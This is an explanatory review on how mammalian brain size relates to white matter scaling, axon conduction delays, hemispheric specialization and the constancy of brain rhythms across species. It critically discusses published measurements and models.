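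Other researchers have found that white matter grows faster than gray. Bush and Allman (2003), in *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex*, measured 45 species and obtained an exponent of 1.28 for the neocortex but only 1.13 for the cerebellum, as one would expect if the cerebellum relies more on local wiring. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* (2010) gives 1.18 for monkeys, apes and humans, after correcting for shared ancestry. Hofman also finds that white matter grows disproportionately in primates. *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species* (2024) tests its method by checking whether its brain scans reproduce the scaling laws.

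The agreement is less informative than it looks, because white matter volume depends on the number, length and thickness of axons. Two species could have the same volume even if one had fewer but thicker axons. The 4/3 rule also relates white matter to gray matter, not to neurons, so it cannot be used to calculate how much white matter an added neuron requires unless the number of neurons in a given amount of gray matter is known.

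De Lussanet (2015), in *How the flow and processing of information shapes the cerebrum*, points out that if gray and white matter grow with different exponents, their sum cannot be an exact power law. De Lussanet proposes instead that the shape of the cortex reflects a trade-off between local and long-range communication, and concludes that adding more long-range connections would make information flow less efficiently. The resulting formula fits surface and volume data from 45 species well with one adjustable number.

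However, de Lussanet assumes 100,000 neurons under every square millimeter of cortex in all mammals. Ventura-Antunes and colleagues found about 46,000 in the mouse, 25,500 in the capybara, and a threefold variation among primates. The good fit is therefore stronger evidence for the formula as a description of shape than for the conclusion about efficiency.

### Why an added neuron costs more in a rodent

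Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported in 2010 that the fraction of cortical neurons with an axon in the white matter falls as primate brains gain neurons. Ventura-Antunes and colleagues then compared five rodents with nine primates and a tree shrew, a close relative of the primates. White matter scales with gray matter at similar rates in the two groups, with exponents of 1.25 in rodents and 1.18 in primates. It scales with the number of neurons much faster in rodents, with an exponent of 2.01, compared with 1.08 in primates.

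To explain the difference, they split the growth of white matter into its parts. The table below shows the effect of doubling the number of neurons in the cortex, calculated from their exponents.

| Quantity | Rodents | Primates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons with an axon in the white matter | × 0.99 | × 0.90 |
| Average length of these axons | × 1.63 | × 1.15 |
| Average cross-section of these axons | × 1.25 | × 1.02 |
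| White matter volume | × 4.0 | × 2.1 |
| Gray matter volume | × 3.0 | × 1.9 |

When the number of neurons doubles, white matter changes by two times the product of the first three factors. In rodents, the share of neurons that send out long axons stays the same, but these axons get longer and thicker. The geometric formula accounts for the result quite well. If w is constant and the cross-section a grows as N^0.318, as Ventura-Antunes and colleagues estimate, then V ∝ N^(1.318 × 3/2), or N^1.98. White matter in rodents grows faster than N^(3/2) because their axons thicken. This probably also explains why the compartment scheme, which assumes constant fiber thickness, fits the mouse but not the capybara.

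Primates save room by limiting all three factors. As the brain grows, their axons hardly thicken, and a smaller share of neurons sends an axon into the white matter. Those two changes alone would give an exponent of about 1.31 in the geometric formula. The measured exponent is lower still because the axons lengthen more slowly than the white matter widens. Ventura-Antunes and colleagues attribute this to folding, which brings parts of the cortex closer together.

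Rodents and primates differ in the same way in gray matter, where neurons get larger in bigger rodent brains but hardly do in bigger primate brains. Ventura-Antunes and colleagues suspect that larger neurons have thicker axons, so a common cause may explain why rodents need more space than primates for both gray and white matter as they add neurons.

Small rodents pack their cortical neurons at least as tightly as small primates do, but rodents with larger brains pack them much more loosely. In these measurements, a million cortical neurons take up 17 cubic millimeters of cortex in a mouse and 24 in a marmoset, a small monkey. Among larger species, they take up 143 in a capybara, 23 in a capuchin monkey and 36 in a baboon.

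The volumes in this comparison were measured directly, but Ventura-Antunes and colleagues inferred all three axon properties from the volume of the white matter, its surface area and the number of non-neuronal cells in it. They used the number of these cells as a stand-in for total axon length, because each cell that makes myelin covers a limited stretch of axon. The factors in the table therefore multiply to the right volume automatically, so this match doesn't show that they are correct. The researchers had one hemisphere each for the agouti and the capybara, the two largest rodents. The fall in the share of primate neurons with long axons is also uncertain, with an exponent of −0.159 ± 0.137.

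### No single price per neuron

Other comparisons show that the mass added with each neuron depends on the animal and the part of the brain. Herculano-Houzel found that in rodents, the mass of the cortex grows as the 1.74 power of its number of neurons, but the mass of the cerebellum grows only as the 1.37 power. In shrews and moles, the mass of the cerebellum grows almost in proportion to its number of neurons, as it does in primates. The cortex of shrews and moles seems to grow steeply, as in rodents, though five species are too few to establish the exponent.

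In primates, too, brain mass grows slightly faster than the number of neurons. The whole-brain exponent of 1.056 came from a calculation that left out humans. *Not All Brains Are Made the Same* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) included them and obtained 1.13, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.05 to 1.21. With the higher exponent, doubling the number of neurons increases brain mass per neuron by about 9 percent instead of 4. In the same data, a primate cortex ten times heavier has about a third fewer neurons per milligram.

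These differences mean that the brain volume needed for each added neuron does not increase in the same way in all mammals. The geometry behind the N^(3/2) rule is sound, but the rule applies only if the number of wires per neuron and their thickness stay constant and their length grows in proportion to the width of the brain. As neurons are added, rodent brains grow faster than the rule predicts and primate brains grow more slowly. By the scaling rules in Herculano-Houzel's 2009 comparison, a 1.5-kilogram brain would have 12 billion neurons if it were a rodent's and 93 billion if it were a primate's. Adding tissue to a brain of that size would add far fewer neurons in a rodent than in a primate, so a limit calculated for one group cannot simply be applied to the other.

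The relation between white and gray matter may not be universal either. In *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species*, Mota, Dos Santos and colleagues (2019) examined several groups of mammals and found that they do not share a single rule for white matter volume as a function of gray matter volume. They also concluded that white matter volume is not optimized to minimize wiring. The groups do share a relation between total cortical volume and gray matter volume divided by the square root of cortical thickness. This relation holds regardless of the number of neurons and follows from the same equation that predicts how much a cortex folds. Two cortices of equal volume and thickness should therefore have the same proportion of white matter, even if one has several times as many neurons.

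The growing share of white matter is a less direct measure of the burden of connecting more neurons than is commonly argued, because it depends on the thickness and folding of the cortex. Primates have more white matter than rodents with the same amount of gray matter, but less than rodents with the same number of neurons.

Primates also give up some long-range communication to stay compact. If the share of neurons with long axons falls as N^−0.159, a cortex with ten times as many neurons has only about seven times as many long-range ones. Each long-range neuron then has to serve more local neurons, so a smaller fraction of the results of local processing can be sent directly to distant areas. A rodent cortex with the same tenfold increase would keep the share of long-range neurons constant, but its volume would grow 45-fold instead of about ninefold. Which cortex loses more depends on how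 much information distant areas need to exchange, which cannot be determined from neuron counts and tissue volumes alone.

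## How distance slows a large brain and what faster axons cost

Conduction delay, the time a signal needs to travel along an axon, is the axon's length divided by the signal's speed. At 5 meters per second, a signal takes 2 milliseconds to travel one centimeter and 20 milliseconds to travel ten. Larger brains therefore need wider axons to keep delays constant.

How much wider an axon must be to carry signals faster depends on whether it has myelin. In an axon without myelin, current spreading along the inside triggers each stretch of membrane in turn. A wider axon has less internal resistance but more membrane to charge, so speed grows only as the square root of diameter. In a myelinated axon, the ion channels sit mainly at gaps in the insulation, and the signal in effect jumps from gap to gap. Wider axons have longer stretches between gaps, and each jump takes about the same time, so speed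 grows in proportion to diameter.

If a brain doubles in width, an axon that crosses it must carry signals twice as fast to deliver them in the same time.

| Change needed | Myelinated axon | Unmyelinated axon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | × 2 | × 2 |
| Diameter | × 2 | × 4 |
| Cross-section | × 4 | × 16 |
| Volume | × 8 | × 32 |

To keep its delay constant, a myelinated axon must widen as it lengthens, so its volume grows as the cube of its length. A brain twice as wide has eight times the volume, so a single axon scaled up this way fills the same share of it. But a larger brain usually has more long axons, and there is no room for them all to widen.

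However large a brain grows, it cannot keep adding fibers that span it without increasing the time signals take to cross. By a common rule of thumb, which goes back to J. B. Hursh's recordings in the 1930s, a myelinated fiber conducts at 6 meters per second for each micrometer of diameter. To cross the whole brain in 10 milliseconds, a fiber must then be at least 1/60,000 as thick as the brain is wide. If such fibers filled the entire brain, there would be 60,000 rows of 60,000, or 3.6 billion, whatever the brain's size. Allowing 20 milliseconds would make room for four times as many. This rough calculation illustrates the limit but does not estimate the number of fibers in a real brain, where most axons are much shorter than the brain is wide.

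A larger diameter and thicker myelin also greatly increase an axon's energy use, even when the axon is not carrying signals, according to *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*. The study found that short connections between human cortical areas have thinner axons than long ones.

### A few fast axons among many slow ones

A brain can avoid most of the added volume by widening only a few axons. Making every axon in a bundle ten times as wide would make the bundle's cross-section a hundred times as large. Widening only one axon in a thousand by that much would enlarge the cross-section of the bundle by about 10 percent.

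Large brains seem to limit delays by making some of their axons faster. In 2008, Samuel Wang and colleagues used an electron microscope to measure axon diameters in the white matter of mammals from shrews to whales. Larger brains had relatively more wide, myelinated axons and fewer thin, unmyelinated ones. The team calculated that the fastest axons would carry a signal across the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds over the whole range of species. If axon diameter stayed fixed, the delay would grow about 19-fold from a mouse to a minke whale, in proportion to brain width as estimated from brain mass.

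Few axons are wide enough to make up for the longer distances in a larger brain. *Uniquely human developmental timing may drive cerebral lateralization and interhemispheric coupling* (Cipollini and Cottrell, 2013) cites Wang's study and an earlier one for the finding that the size of the largest 0.1 percent of axons in the corpus callosum varies with brain size. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* likewise reports that most callosal axons have similar diameters across species, while a few are much wider in larger brains.

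Average axon diameter therefore changes little with brain size. Karbowski cites measurements by Olivares and colleagues in the corpus callosum of six mammals, where average axon diameter scaled as the 0.066 power of gray matter volume. At that rate, a brain with a thousand times as much gray matter would have axons only 1.6 times as wide on average. If axons lengthen in proportion to the width of the brain, they would be ten times as long, and the average delay would rise about sixfold.

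Primates show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Roberto Caminiti and colleagues compared callosal axons in macaques, chimpanzees and humans in *Evolution amplified processing with temporally dispersed slow neuronal connectivity in primates* (2009). Chimpanzee axons were slightly wider on average than macaque axons, because chimpanzees had more large ones, but human axons were no wider than chimpanzee axons. The expected delay between the hemispheres doubled from macaque to human, and the range of delays grew about threefold. A human brain has 17 times the mass of a macaque's and is about 2.6 times as wide, so human axons would have to be 2.6 times as wide to keep delays constant, with almost seven times the cross-sectional area.

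One set of measurements seems to contradict this. *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities* reports crossing times of about 4 to 11 milliseconds in rats, based on its own recordings and earlier ones, and notes that times in monkeys and humans are comparable despite the longer distances. But these experiments time the early peak of a response, and many of them stimulate motor or sensory areas, which have some of the thickest callosal axons. They are good evidence that the fast connections compensate for distance, but much weaker evidence about the slow connections, which are the majority.

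### How long signals take in the human brain

Direct measurements in people come mostly from patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Doctors stimulate one site with a brief electrical pulse and record the response at another. In *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026) combined such recordings from 17 people with diffusion MRI, which traced the routes through four major bundles of white matter. Speeds varied greatly both within and between bundles. Most connections were slow and a few were very fast. The axon diameters implied by these speeds were similar to those in post-mortem tissue.

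Estimates of the typical speed depend heavily on the method. *Macroscale traveling waves evoked by single-pulse stimulation of the human brain* reports speeds from 0.1 to 9.6 meters per second, with 3.1 for waves along white matter. It also cites a median of 3.9 from a large database of patients. At 3.9 meters per second, a signal takes about 26 milliseconds to travel 10 centimeters. *Connectivity Gradient in the Human Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus* gives 13.2 meters per second, at which the same trip would take 7.6 milliseconds.

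The higher figure is weak evidence. It is the slope of a line relating the start of the response to the straight-line distance between two sites, and distance explained less than 5 percent of the variation. The start of a response also reflects the first signals to arrive rather than typical ones. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* warns that electrical recordings often favor fast axons for technical reasons, so they underestimate how many signals arrive late.

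Delays also differ between regions. In *Diameter, length, speed, and conduction delay of callosal axons*, Caminiti, Carducci and colleagues (2013) found that delays between the human hemispheres were shortest for movement and touch areas and longest for temporal, parietal and visual areas. According to the 2009 study, callosal axons between the primary visual areas are fairly thick, so the long visual delays are probably due to a long route.

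Signals spend time at synapses as well as in axons. Itoh, Konoike and colleagues (2022), in *Cerebral cortical processing time is elongated in human brain evolution*, recorded responses to sounds from the scalps of awake humans and other primates and found that an early cortical response came later in humans. They attribute this to the accumulated processing time of more neurons. Scalp recordings cannot separate the time added by more neurons from the time added by longer axons, so the study supports the general claim that larger brains respond later, but not any particular estimate of conduction delay.

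### Whether delay makes the hemispheres specialize

If signals take too long to cross a large brain, the brain could handle urgent tasks on one side. In *Time is of the essence*, Ringo, Doty and colleagues (1994) proposed this as an explanation for hemispheric specialization, the tendency of the left and right halves of the brain to take on different tasks. They estimated that a signal takes more than 25 milliseconds to travel one way along an average myelinated axon between the human temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain.

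The few very fast axons can handle simple messages, but a task involving fine detail may need more capacity than they have. A single crossing by the slower axons might be tolerable, but some tasks may require the hemispheres to exchange results repeatedly before reaching an answer, and five round trips take a quarter of a second. Gathering all the neurons for such a task in one hemisphere would be quicker. Tasks that share neurons would then end up on the same side, and the hemispheres would become specialized. The conjecture predicts highly specialized hemispheres in elephants and whales.

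Ringo and colleagues supported the argument with a simulation, which Cipollini and Cottrell describe and reanalyze. The simulated network had two halves and learned to match each string of binary digits to another. Connections within a half took one time step, while those between the halves took one step in some networks and ten in others. The networks had between 15 and 75 steps to produce an answer. After training, the researchers cut the connections between the halves. When the networks had only 15 to 30 steps, the cut did more damage to those with fast connections between the halves, which suggested that halves with slow connections between them had learned to rely less on each other. The difference disappeared when the networks had more time.

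Cipollini and Cottrell found two problems with this simulation. Both halves sent their results to the same output units over fast connections, so the halves could still coordinate without the slow ones. Also, when the researchers shifted the fast network's curve by nine steps, the difference between the two delays, it overlapped the slow network's curve, so the slow connections had only delayed cooperation between the halves.

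This is a strong objection to the common claim that a brain of human size must become specialized. It is weaker against the original conjecture, which concerned only tasks with little time to spare. If two halves need ten steps to start cooperating and the task allows 15, a fixed delay is a serious handicap. Still, the shared outputs make the simulation poor evidence for the conjecture. Asymmetries also occur in animals with small brains, where long delays cannot be the cause.

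Cipollini and Cottrell suggest that unreliable timing matters more than long delays. Many callosal axons in newborns are very thin, which makes their timing erratic. The hemispheres might therefore develop separately at first and cooperate closely once the axons thicken and gain myelin. To test this, they trained 25 networks with separate outputs for each half, and 25 more with the same delays but random noise in the connections between the halves. The noisy networks learned more slowly, and cutting those connections harmed them less. Noise alone can therefore make the halves more independent, at least in a network with 15 internal units on each side.

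A comparison across species gave the conjecture little support. In *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals*, Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues (2023) published their predictions in advance, then collected data on hand, paw or foot preference in 28 species. If long delays favor specialization, species with larger brains should have fewer individuals without a preferred side. The proportion of such individuals was not significantly related to brain mass or number of neurons. Larger-brained species had more right-preferring individuals and fewer left-preferring ones, which the conjecture does not predict. Ocklenburg and colleagues suggest that social animals may benefit from sharing a preferred side.

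The test measured only limb preference, which is one kind of asymmetry and could depend almost entirely on how a species uses its limbs. Primates made up a large part of the sample, and some of the other species were marsupials, which have no corpus callosum. The sample contained no elephants or whales, the animals for which Ringo and colleagues made their boldest prediction. *Imaging evolution of the primate brain* notes that even among primates, no one has yet comprehensively compared functional specialization.

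### Karbowski's trade-off

Karbowski's formula for connections between cortical areas includes the number of areas, K, and the share of connected pairs, Q, and can be extended to include the average conduction delay between areas, τ. In Karbowski's ideal design, a growing brain would add areas quickly, so that more of them could specialize, while keeping Q constant and preventing τ from rising.

The derivation starts with the volume of white matter, W, which is proportional to the number of neurons, N, times the average length of their axons, L, times the square of the axons' diameter, d:

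W ∝ N·L·d².

In myelinated axons, speed is proportional to diameter, so τ ∝ L/d. The diameter needed for a given delay is therefore d ∝ L/τ, and substituting this gives

W ∝ N·L³/τ².

This is the same cubic cost as in the table above. The length L depends on how many areas there are and how densely they connect. When Q is small, the earlier formula reduces to Q ∝ (L/K)², so L ∝ K·Q^(1/2). Karbowski also takes N as proportional to the 0.9 power of gray matter volume, G. Putting these together and dividing by G gives

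W/G ∝ G^(−0.1)·K³·Q^(3/2)/τ².

Doubling the number of areas, with Q and τ unchanged, multiplies the ratio of white to gray matter by eight. Doubling Q multiplies it by 2.8, and halving τ multiplies it by four. These factors multiply when the changes are combined, so a brain can have all three improvements only by devoting more and more of its volume to white matter, which would push the areas farther apart and lengthen the axons again.

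If K grew as the 0.4 power of gray matter volume while Q and τ stayed constant, the ratio of white to gray matter would grow as G^1.1. White matter's share of the cortex would rise from the mouse's 8 percent to 52 percent after a tenfold increase in gray matter and 93 percent after a hundredfold increase. Humans have about 6,000 times as much gray matter as mice, but their white matter share is only 44 percent.

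Real brains compromise to keep the share down. Karbowski estimates that τ rises as G^0.20 and Q falls as G^−0.28. With these exponents, the ratio grows as G^0.28, so white matter grows as G^1.28. This is close to the exponents of 1.23 to 1.28 measured by Zhang and Sejnowski, and by Bush and Allman. The match depends on the lower of Karbowski's two estimates for axon length, which comes from four species. The higher estimate would make white matter grow as about G^1.45, faster than in any of these measurements.

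The approximation for small Q is harder to defend now that tracing studies have found densities of 0.62 in monkeys and 0.97 in mice. Karbowski's full formula replaces Q with −ln(1 − Q), which rises steeply as Q approaches 1. Under the full formula, going from 0.62 to 0.97 would require about seven times as much white matter, compared with twice as much under the approximation. The trade-off for densely connected brains is therefore probably harsher than the approximation suggests, but the trade-off's exponents are unreliable.

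The formula also treats every long axon as average, so it leaves out the saving from widening only a few. Karbowski concludes that brains probably sacrifice some computational power to limit their size. This may be true compared with the ideal design, but it does not mean that a larger brain computes less than a smaller one. The larger brain has more areas and neurons, and the formula does not compare these gains with the longer delays.

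### Latency, throughput and the cost of speed

A longer axon raises latency without lowering throughput. The reanalysis of Ringo's network is consistent with this, since slow connections made cooperation start later but had no other visible effect.

Thicker axons shorten the delay but can reduce throughput. If all the axons in a corpus callosum of fixed cross-section doubled in diameter, signals would cross in half the time, but only a quarter as many axons would fit. Unless each axon then carried four times as much information per second, the callosum's total throughput would fall. A brain with limited space for wiring therefore has to trade the number of connections against their speed, which limits its performance on tasks that need both speed and detail.

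Axons also differ in delay, so signals that leave one area together arrive at different times, and the spread is greater in humans than in macaques. This can cause problems, depending on how long the receiving neuron's response lasts. Wang (2004), in *Speed Limits in Mammalian Brains*, gives 10 to 100 milliseconds for a synaptic potential (the voltage change that an incoming signal produces) and 10 to 200 milliseconds for conduction across the brain. A spread of 5 milliseconds would hardly matter to most neurons, but with a spread of 100 milliseconds, the response to the first signals would often have faded before the last ones arrived.

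A brain might learn to compensate for a constant delay, but not for one that varies at random. Wang and colleagues (2008) found that timing is likely to be least precise in unmyelinated axons, and suggested that these axons convey information by their rate of firing instead of the exact timing of each pulse. At 20 pulses per second, each axon delivers only one pulse every 50 milliseconds on average, so a receiving neuron has to wait longer than that or combine signals from many axons to estimate the rate. Either way, the same number of axons conveys less information per second than it could with precise timing.

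*Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* suggests that long conduction times may also be useful, and Cipollini and Cottrell cite work in which a wider range of delays supports a wider range of brain rhythms. But delays still limit two regions that must wait for each other's signals. If a signal takes 25 milliseconds each way, the regions can complete at most 20 exchanges per second, however many axons of the same kind connect them.

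## Why brain rhythms keep nearly the same tempo in small and large brains

Most brain rhythms are hardly slower in large brains than in small ones, even though signals take longer to cross a larger brain. A brain rhythm is a regular rise and fall in the activity of many neurons at once, which an electrode records as a wave. Its frequency is the number of cycles per second, in hertz (Hz).

Many rhythms depend on inhibitory neurons, which suppress the cells they contact. When a group of inhibitory neurons fires together, the cells around them go quiet for a moment and then become excitable again. A signal that arrives while a cell is excitable is more likely to make it fire. Signals from different regions therefore have to arrive within the same short window to have their full combined effect.

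A given delay matters more in a fast rhythm than in a slow one. At 40 Hz, a cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, so a 12-millisecond delay is about half a cycle. If two regions oscillate in step with that delay between them, a signal sent when one is most excitable reaches the other when it is least excitable. At 10 Hz, the same delay is about an eighth of a cycle. Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer (2013), in *Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing*, argue that a growing brain must either allow a longer window for signals to arrive, which slows its operations, or compensate for the distance.

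### Frequencies across species

Mammal brains differ up to 17,000-fold in volume, but when Buzsáki and colleagues collected published recordings from many mammals, they found that most brain rhythms have nearly the same frequency in all of them. A brain with 17,000 times the volume is about 26 times as wide. If rhythms slowed in proportion to width, a 40 Hz rhythm in the smallest brain would run at about 1.6 Hz in the largest. Rhythms elsewhere in the body do slow down in larger animals. Mice take about 100 breaths a minute, while large aquatic mammals may take one every two minutes. *The brain timewise* points out that heart rate also falls with body size.

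The table below uses the conventional alpha, beta and gamma ranges listed in *Universal rhythmic architecture uncovers two modes of neural dynamics* (Karvat, Crespo-García and colleagues, 2026). The other figures come from Buzsáki and colleagues. Theta and ripples are prominent in the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential to memory and navigation.

| Rhythm | Typical setting | Frequency (Hz) | One cycle (ms) |
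|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Rest with eyes closed | 8–13, similar across species | 77–125 |
| Sleep spindles | Short bursts during sleep | 10–18, similar across species | 56–100 |
| Beta | Control of movement | 13–30, similar across species | 33–77 |
| Gamma | Local processing, such as vision | 30–80, similar across species | 13–33 |
| Hippocampal theta | Movement and memory | Rodents 6–10, carnivores 4–6, humans 1–4 | 100–167, 167–250, 250–1,000 |
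| Hippocampal ripples | Brief bursts during sleep and rest | Mice 160–180, rats 130–160, humans about 110 | 6, 7, 9 |

Even the two exceptions, theta rhythms and ripples, slow much less than brain width increases. A human brain is about 15 times as wide as a mouse's, but the middle of the theta range falls only from 8 to 2.5 Hz, a little over threefold, and ripples slow by about a third.

Some of the constancy may come from the way researchers name rhythms. Buzsáki and colleagues note that most names refer to a frequency band, not a mechanism. If a 40 Hz gamma rhythm slowed to 20 Hz in a larger brain, researchers would probably call it beta, and the gamma band would look unchanged. Sleep spindles are better evidence of constancy, because researchers can recognize them by their shape and the stage of sleep. They look much alike in rats, rabbits, cats and humans. Theta and ripples, which researchers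 identify largely by their place in the hippocampus, are the two rhythms that vary.

### How distant regions could keep time

Many rhythms arise in small circuits, so their frequency does not depend on the size of the brain. In a gamma rhythm, pyramidal cells excite nearby inhibitory cells, which silence the pyramidal cells until the inhibition wears off. The length of the cycle depends on the properties of these cells and their synapses. Spindles arise in the thalamus, which exchanges signals with most of the cortex. Buzsáki and colleagues suggest that spindle frequency stays the same across brain sizes because the ion channels and synapses in the thalamus stay the same.

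Local circuits can explain why distant regions have the same frequency, but not why their cycles line up. Gamma rhythms in the two hemispheres can synchronize, even in humans. In a mouse, the hemispheres are about 5 to 10 millimeters apart, and a signal traveling at 5 meters per second takes 1 to 2 milliseconds to cross. In a human, the distance is 70 to 140 millimeters, so a signal at the same speed would take 14 to 28 milliseconds, more than half of a 40 Hz cycle. To match the mouse's delay, human signals would have to travel at 70 meters per second.

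Only the widest human axons come close to that speed, but a few may be enough to coordinate timing, because a timing signal carries little detail. Buzsáki and colleagues point out that some wide axons belong to inhibitory neurons, and models suggest these neurons are important for synchronizing gamma across the brain.

Synchrony between the hemispheres can depend on the long axons of the corpus callosum. Slow oscillations are waves that sweep across the cortex, especially during deep sleep. In mice born without a callosum, and in cats after surgeons cut it, these waves are largely independent in the two hemispheres.

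The waves also travel much faster in humans, at 1.2 to 7.0 meters per second, compared with 0.02 to 0.1 in rats. Buzsáki and colleagues think the higher speed allows corresponding regions to keep similar timing in both species. But the human waves are 60 to 70 times as fast, comparing slowest with slowest and fastest with fastest, while the human brain is only about nine times as wide. Human waves would therefore cross the brain in roughly a seventh of the time rat waves take. The speeds come from separate studies, and differences in method may account for some of the gap. The rat waves are also at least 50 times slower than the 5 meters per second in the mouse example, so something besides conduction along axons must slow them. Each patch of cortex probably takes time to activate the next, so the higher speed in humans is weak evidence for faster axons.

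### Synchrony despite delay

Regions can also synchronize through slow connections. Suppose that A and B each exchange signals with a third region, R, but not with each other. Each region fires every 25 milliseconds when left alone, and signals take 10 milliseconds to travel between R and either of the others:

- R fires, and its signals reach A and B 10 milliseconds later, making both fire at once;
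- the signals from A and B reach R after another 10 milliseconds and make it fire again.

A and B now fire together every 20 milliseconds, although a signal takes 20 milliseconds to travel between them. Viriyopase, Bojak and colleagues (2012) proved in *When Long-Range Zero-Lag Synchronization is Feasible in Cortical Networks* that, for a simple model neuron, this pattern is stable when the connections are strong enough. If A and B drift slightly out of step, the next signal from R realigns them.

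The arrangement does not always work. Viriyopase and colleagues considered only delays shorter than half a cycle. With fairly weak connections and a delay of a quarter of a cycle, about 90 percent of starting conditions left A and B permanently out of step. A and B synchronized much more easily with a more realistic model neuron, in which an incoming signal can postpone the next firing as well as hasten it. They also synchronized more easily when synapses could strengthen or weaken according to the timing of the signals.

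*Mechanisms of Zero-Lag Synchronization in Cortical Motifs* (Gollo, Mirasso and colleagues, 2014) compared several proposed mechanisms and found that a relay of this kind is the most robust to noise and to mismatches between regions. A shared source that drives A and B without receiving signals back was unreliable.

The thalamus could serve as the relay, but the evidence from human sleep is mixed. Ripples also occur in the human cortex, where they can line up across long distances. *Thalamic spindles and Up states coordinate cortical and hippocampal co-ripples in humans* reports that the thalamus has ripples too, but that they rarely coincide with cortical ripples and so probably do not synchronize them. Thalamic spindles and Up states (periods of heightened activity during sleep) did seem to influence when ripples occurred together in different regions. A slower rhythm may therefore activate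 distant regions at the same time without setting the timing of each fast cycle.

A relay does not eliminate the delays caused by distance. In the example, the cycle lasts twice the delay, so increasing the delay from 10 to 12 milliseconds would lengthen the cycle from 20 to 24. A and B would stay synchronized, but at a lower frequency. Even when A and B fire in unison, B cannot respond to something new in A for at least 20 milliseconds.

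### Why the frequencies stay the same

Buzsáki and colleagues conclude that timing takes priority over other features of the brain, and that the brain's wiring and axon widths have evolved to preserve it. On this view, brains have escaped the delay problem mainly by giving up space to thick axons. They cite breathing as evidence that nervous systems can change their rhythms when a species needs it, which would mean that the constant rhythms of the cortex serve a purpose.

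A simpler possible explanation for the constancy is that frequencies depend on properties of cells and small circuits that hardly differ among mammals, such as how long a neuron can add up incoming signals. Buzsáki and colleagues discuss several such constraints, including the timing rules by which synapses change strength and the speed at which muscle proteins contract. If this explanation is right, a 40 Hz rhythm in a human would show that human circuits resemble a mouse's, but not how well distant regions communicate.

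The comparison with breathing is not very convincing, because breathing must match the body's need for oxygen and depends on different circuits. Mice provide better evidence that the brain's own rhythms can change. In one study that Buzsáki and colleagues cite, a single gene could explain more than 80 percent of the variation between strains in theta frequency during REM sleep. Mouse strains differ little in brain size, so this suggests that a rhythm can speed up or slow down for reasons unrelated to distance.

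The two explanations are compatible. Cells may fix the length of the window, and a larger brain may then need faster axons to deliver signals within it. In that case, constant frequencies make the delay problem harder, because the time allowed does not grow with the brain. For example, a delay of 25 milliseconds takes up a whole cycle at 40 Hz.

Frequencies alone can't show whether evolution has solved this problem. A test would need to measure how closely the same pairs of regions synchronize in small and large brains. Buzsáki and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how long-range wiring and thick axons keep rhythms constant. They also suggest that longer delays contribute to the reversible cognitive symptoms of multiple sclerosis, a disease that damages myelin. The disease is an appealing natural experiment because it increases delays while brain size stays about the same,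 but damaged axons may also fail to carry signals at all, which could cause symptoms too.

### Whether human ripples are slower

The change in ripple frequency is hard to interpret because researchers disagree about which fast bursts in humans are ripples. *A machine learning toolbox for the analysis of sharp-wave ripples* notes that almost all knowledge of ripple mechanisms comes from rats and mice. *A consensus statement on detection of hippocampal sharp wave ripples* gives a ripple frequency range of 80 to 120 Hz in the human medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus.

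Van Schalkwijk and Helfrich (2026), in *Aperiodic 1/f noise drives ripple activity in humans*, tested how often detection methods mistake noise for ripples. They searched for ripples in recordings from 14 patients and in artificial signals with the same background noise but no rhythms. In the medial temporal lobe, noise could account for a median of 77 percent of the apparent ripples during wakefulness and 23 percent during deep sleep.

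Of the five detection methods examined, four searched for ripples only at or below 120 Hz. Such a method would miss a human ripple at 170 Hz, the middle of the mouse range, so it cannot confirm that human ripples are slower than mouse ripples. Recordings from deep sleep that cover a wider range of frequencies would be more reliable. Even if human ripples are slower, the cause may be differences in local circuits, since ripples can start and stay within a small part of the hippocampus.

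### Theta as a test case

Theta is more relevant to the delay problem because it spans the hippocampus. In rats, each cycle travels along the structure as a wave, with the far end half a cycle behind the near end. Buzsáki and colleagues describe the hippocampus as a single large module whose cells send axons through much of its volume. Thickening enough of these axons to speed up their signals would take a great deal of space, so theta may have slowed instead. Half a cycle lasts 63 milliseconds at 8 Hz and 200 milliseconds at 2.5 Hz, so a wave in the human hippocampus would have about three times as long to travel the same fraction of its length.

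If theta frequency depended only on the properties of single cells, human cells should respond most strongly to lower frequencies than mouse cells do. Mertens, Leibner and colleagues (2024), in *Morpho-electric diversity of human hippocampal CA1 pyramidal neurons*, tested this in tissue surgeons removed from six patients. They applied currents of varying frequency to 41 neurons and found the frequency at which each responded most strongly. The median was 2.9 Hz, well within the human theta range, but it was also 2.9 Hz in mice, whose theta runs at 4 to 10 Hz. The frequency at which these cells respond most strongly therefore does not explain why theta differs between the two species.

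This result fits a limit set by distance but does not show that one exists, because other cells and synapses could also determine the frequency. *Theta oscillations optimize a speed-precision trade-off in phase coding neurons* suggests that different kinds of pyramidal cells may be tuned to different theta rhythms.

*A learning-evoked slow-oscillatory architecture paces population activity for offline reactivation* (Causse, Curot and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for a slow human rhythm. It recorded brain activity in 27 epilepsy patients as they learned which people in a set of photographs knew each other. Bursts at about 2 Hz became stronger during learning and recall, while rhythms at 1 and 6 Hz did not. Neurons in and around the hippocampus timed their firing to the 2 Hz rhythm, and patients best remembered the photographs that evoked it most strongly. Causse and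 colleagues interpret this as the same kind of coordination as rodent theta, at a pace suited to a larger brain, though they do not claim that the two rhythms are direct counterparts.

Karvat and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They measured how regularly each frequency repeats in recordings from the hippocampus of 12 patients and 11 rats, and found similar bands in both species. The strongest rhythm in the rats, at about 8 Hz, fell in the band they call alpha in humans. They suggest that rodent theta may be the counterpart of human alpha. If so, comparing rodent theta with a slower human rhythm would make the rhythm appear to slow down in humans.

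But a shared frequency does not prove a shared function, and their method labels the dominant peak between 6 and 14 Hz as alpha in any species. They also did not analyze frequencies below 3 Hz, so the comparison largely excludes the rhythm that Causse and colleagues found.

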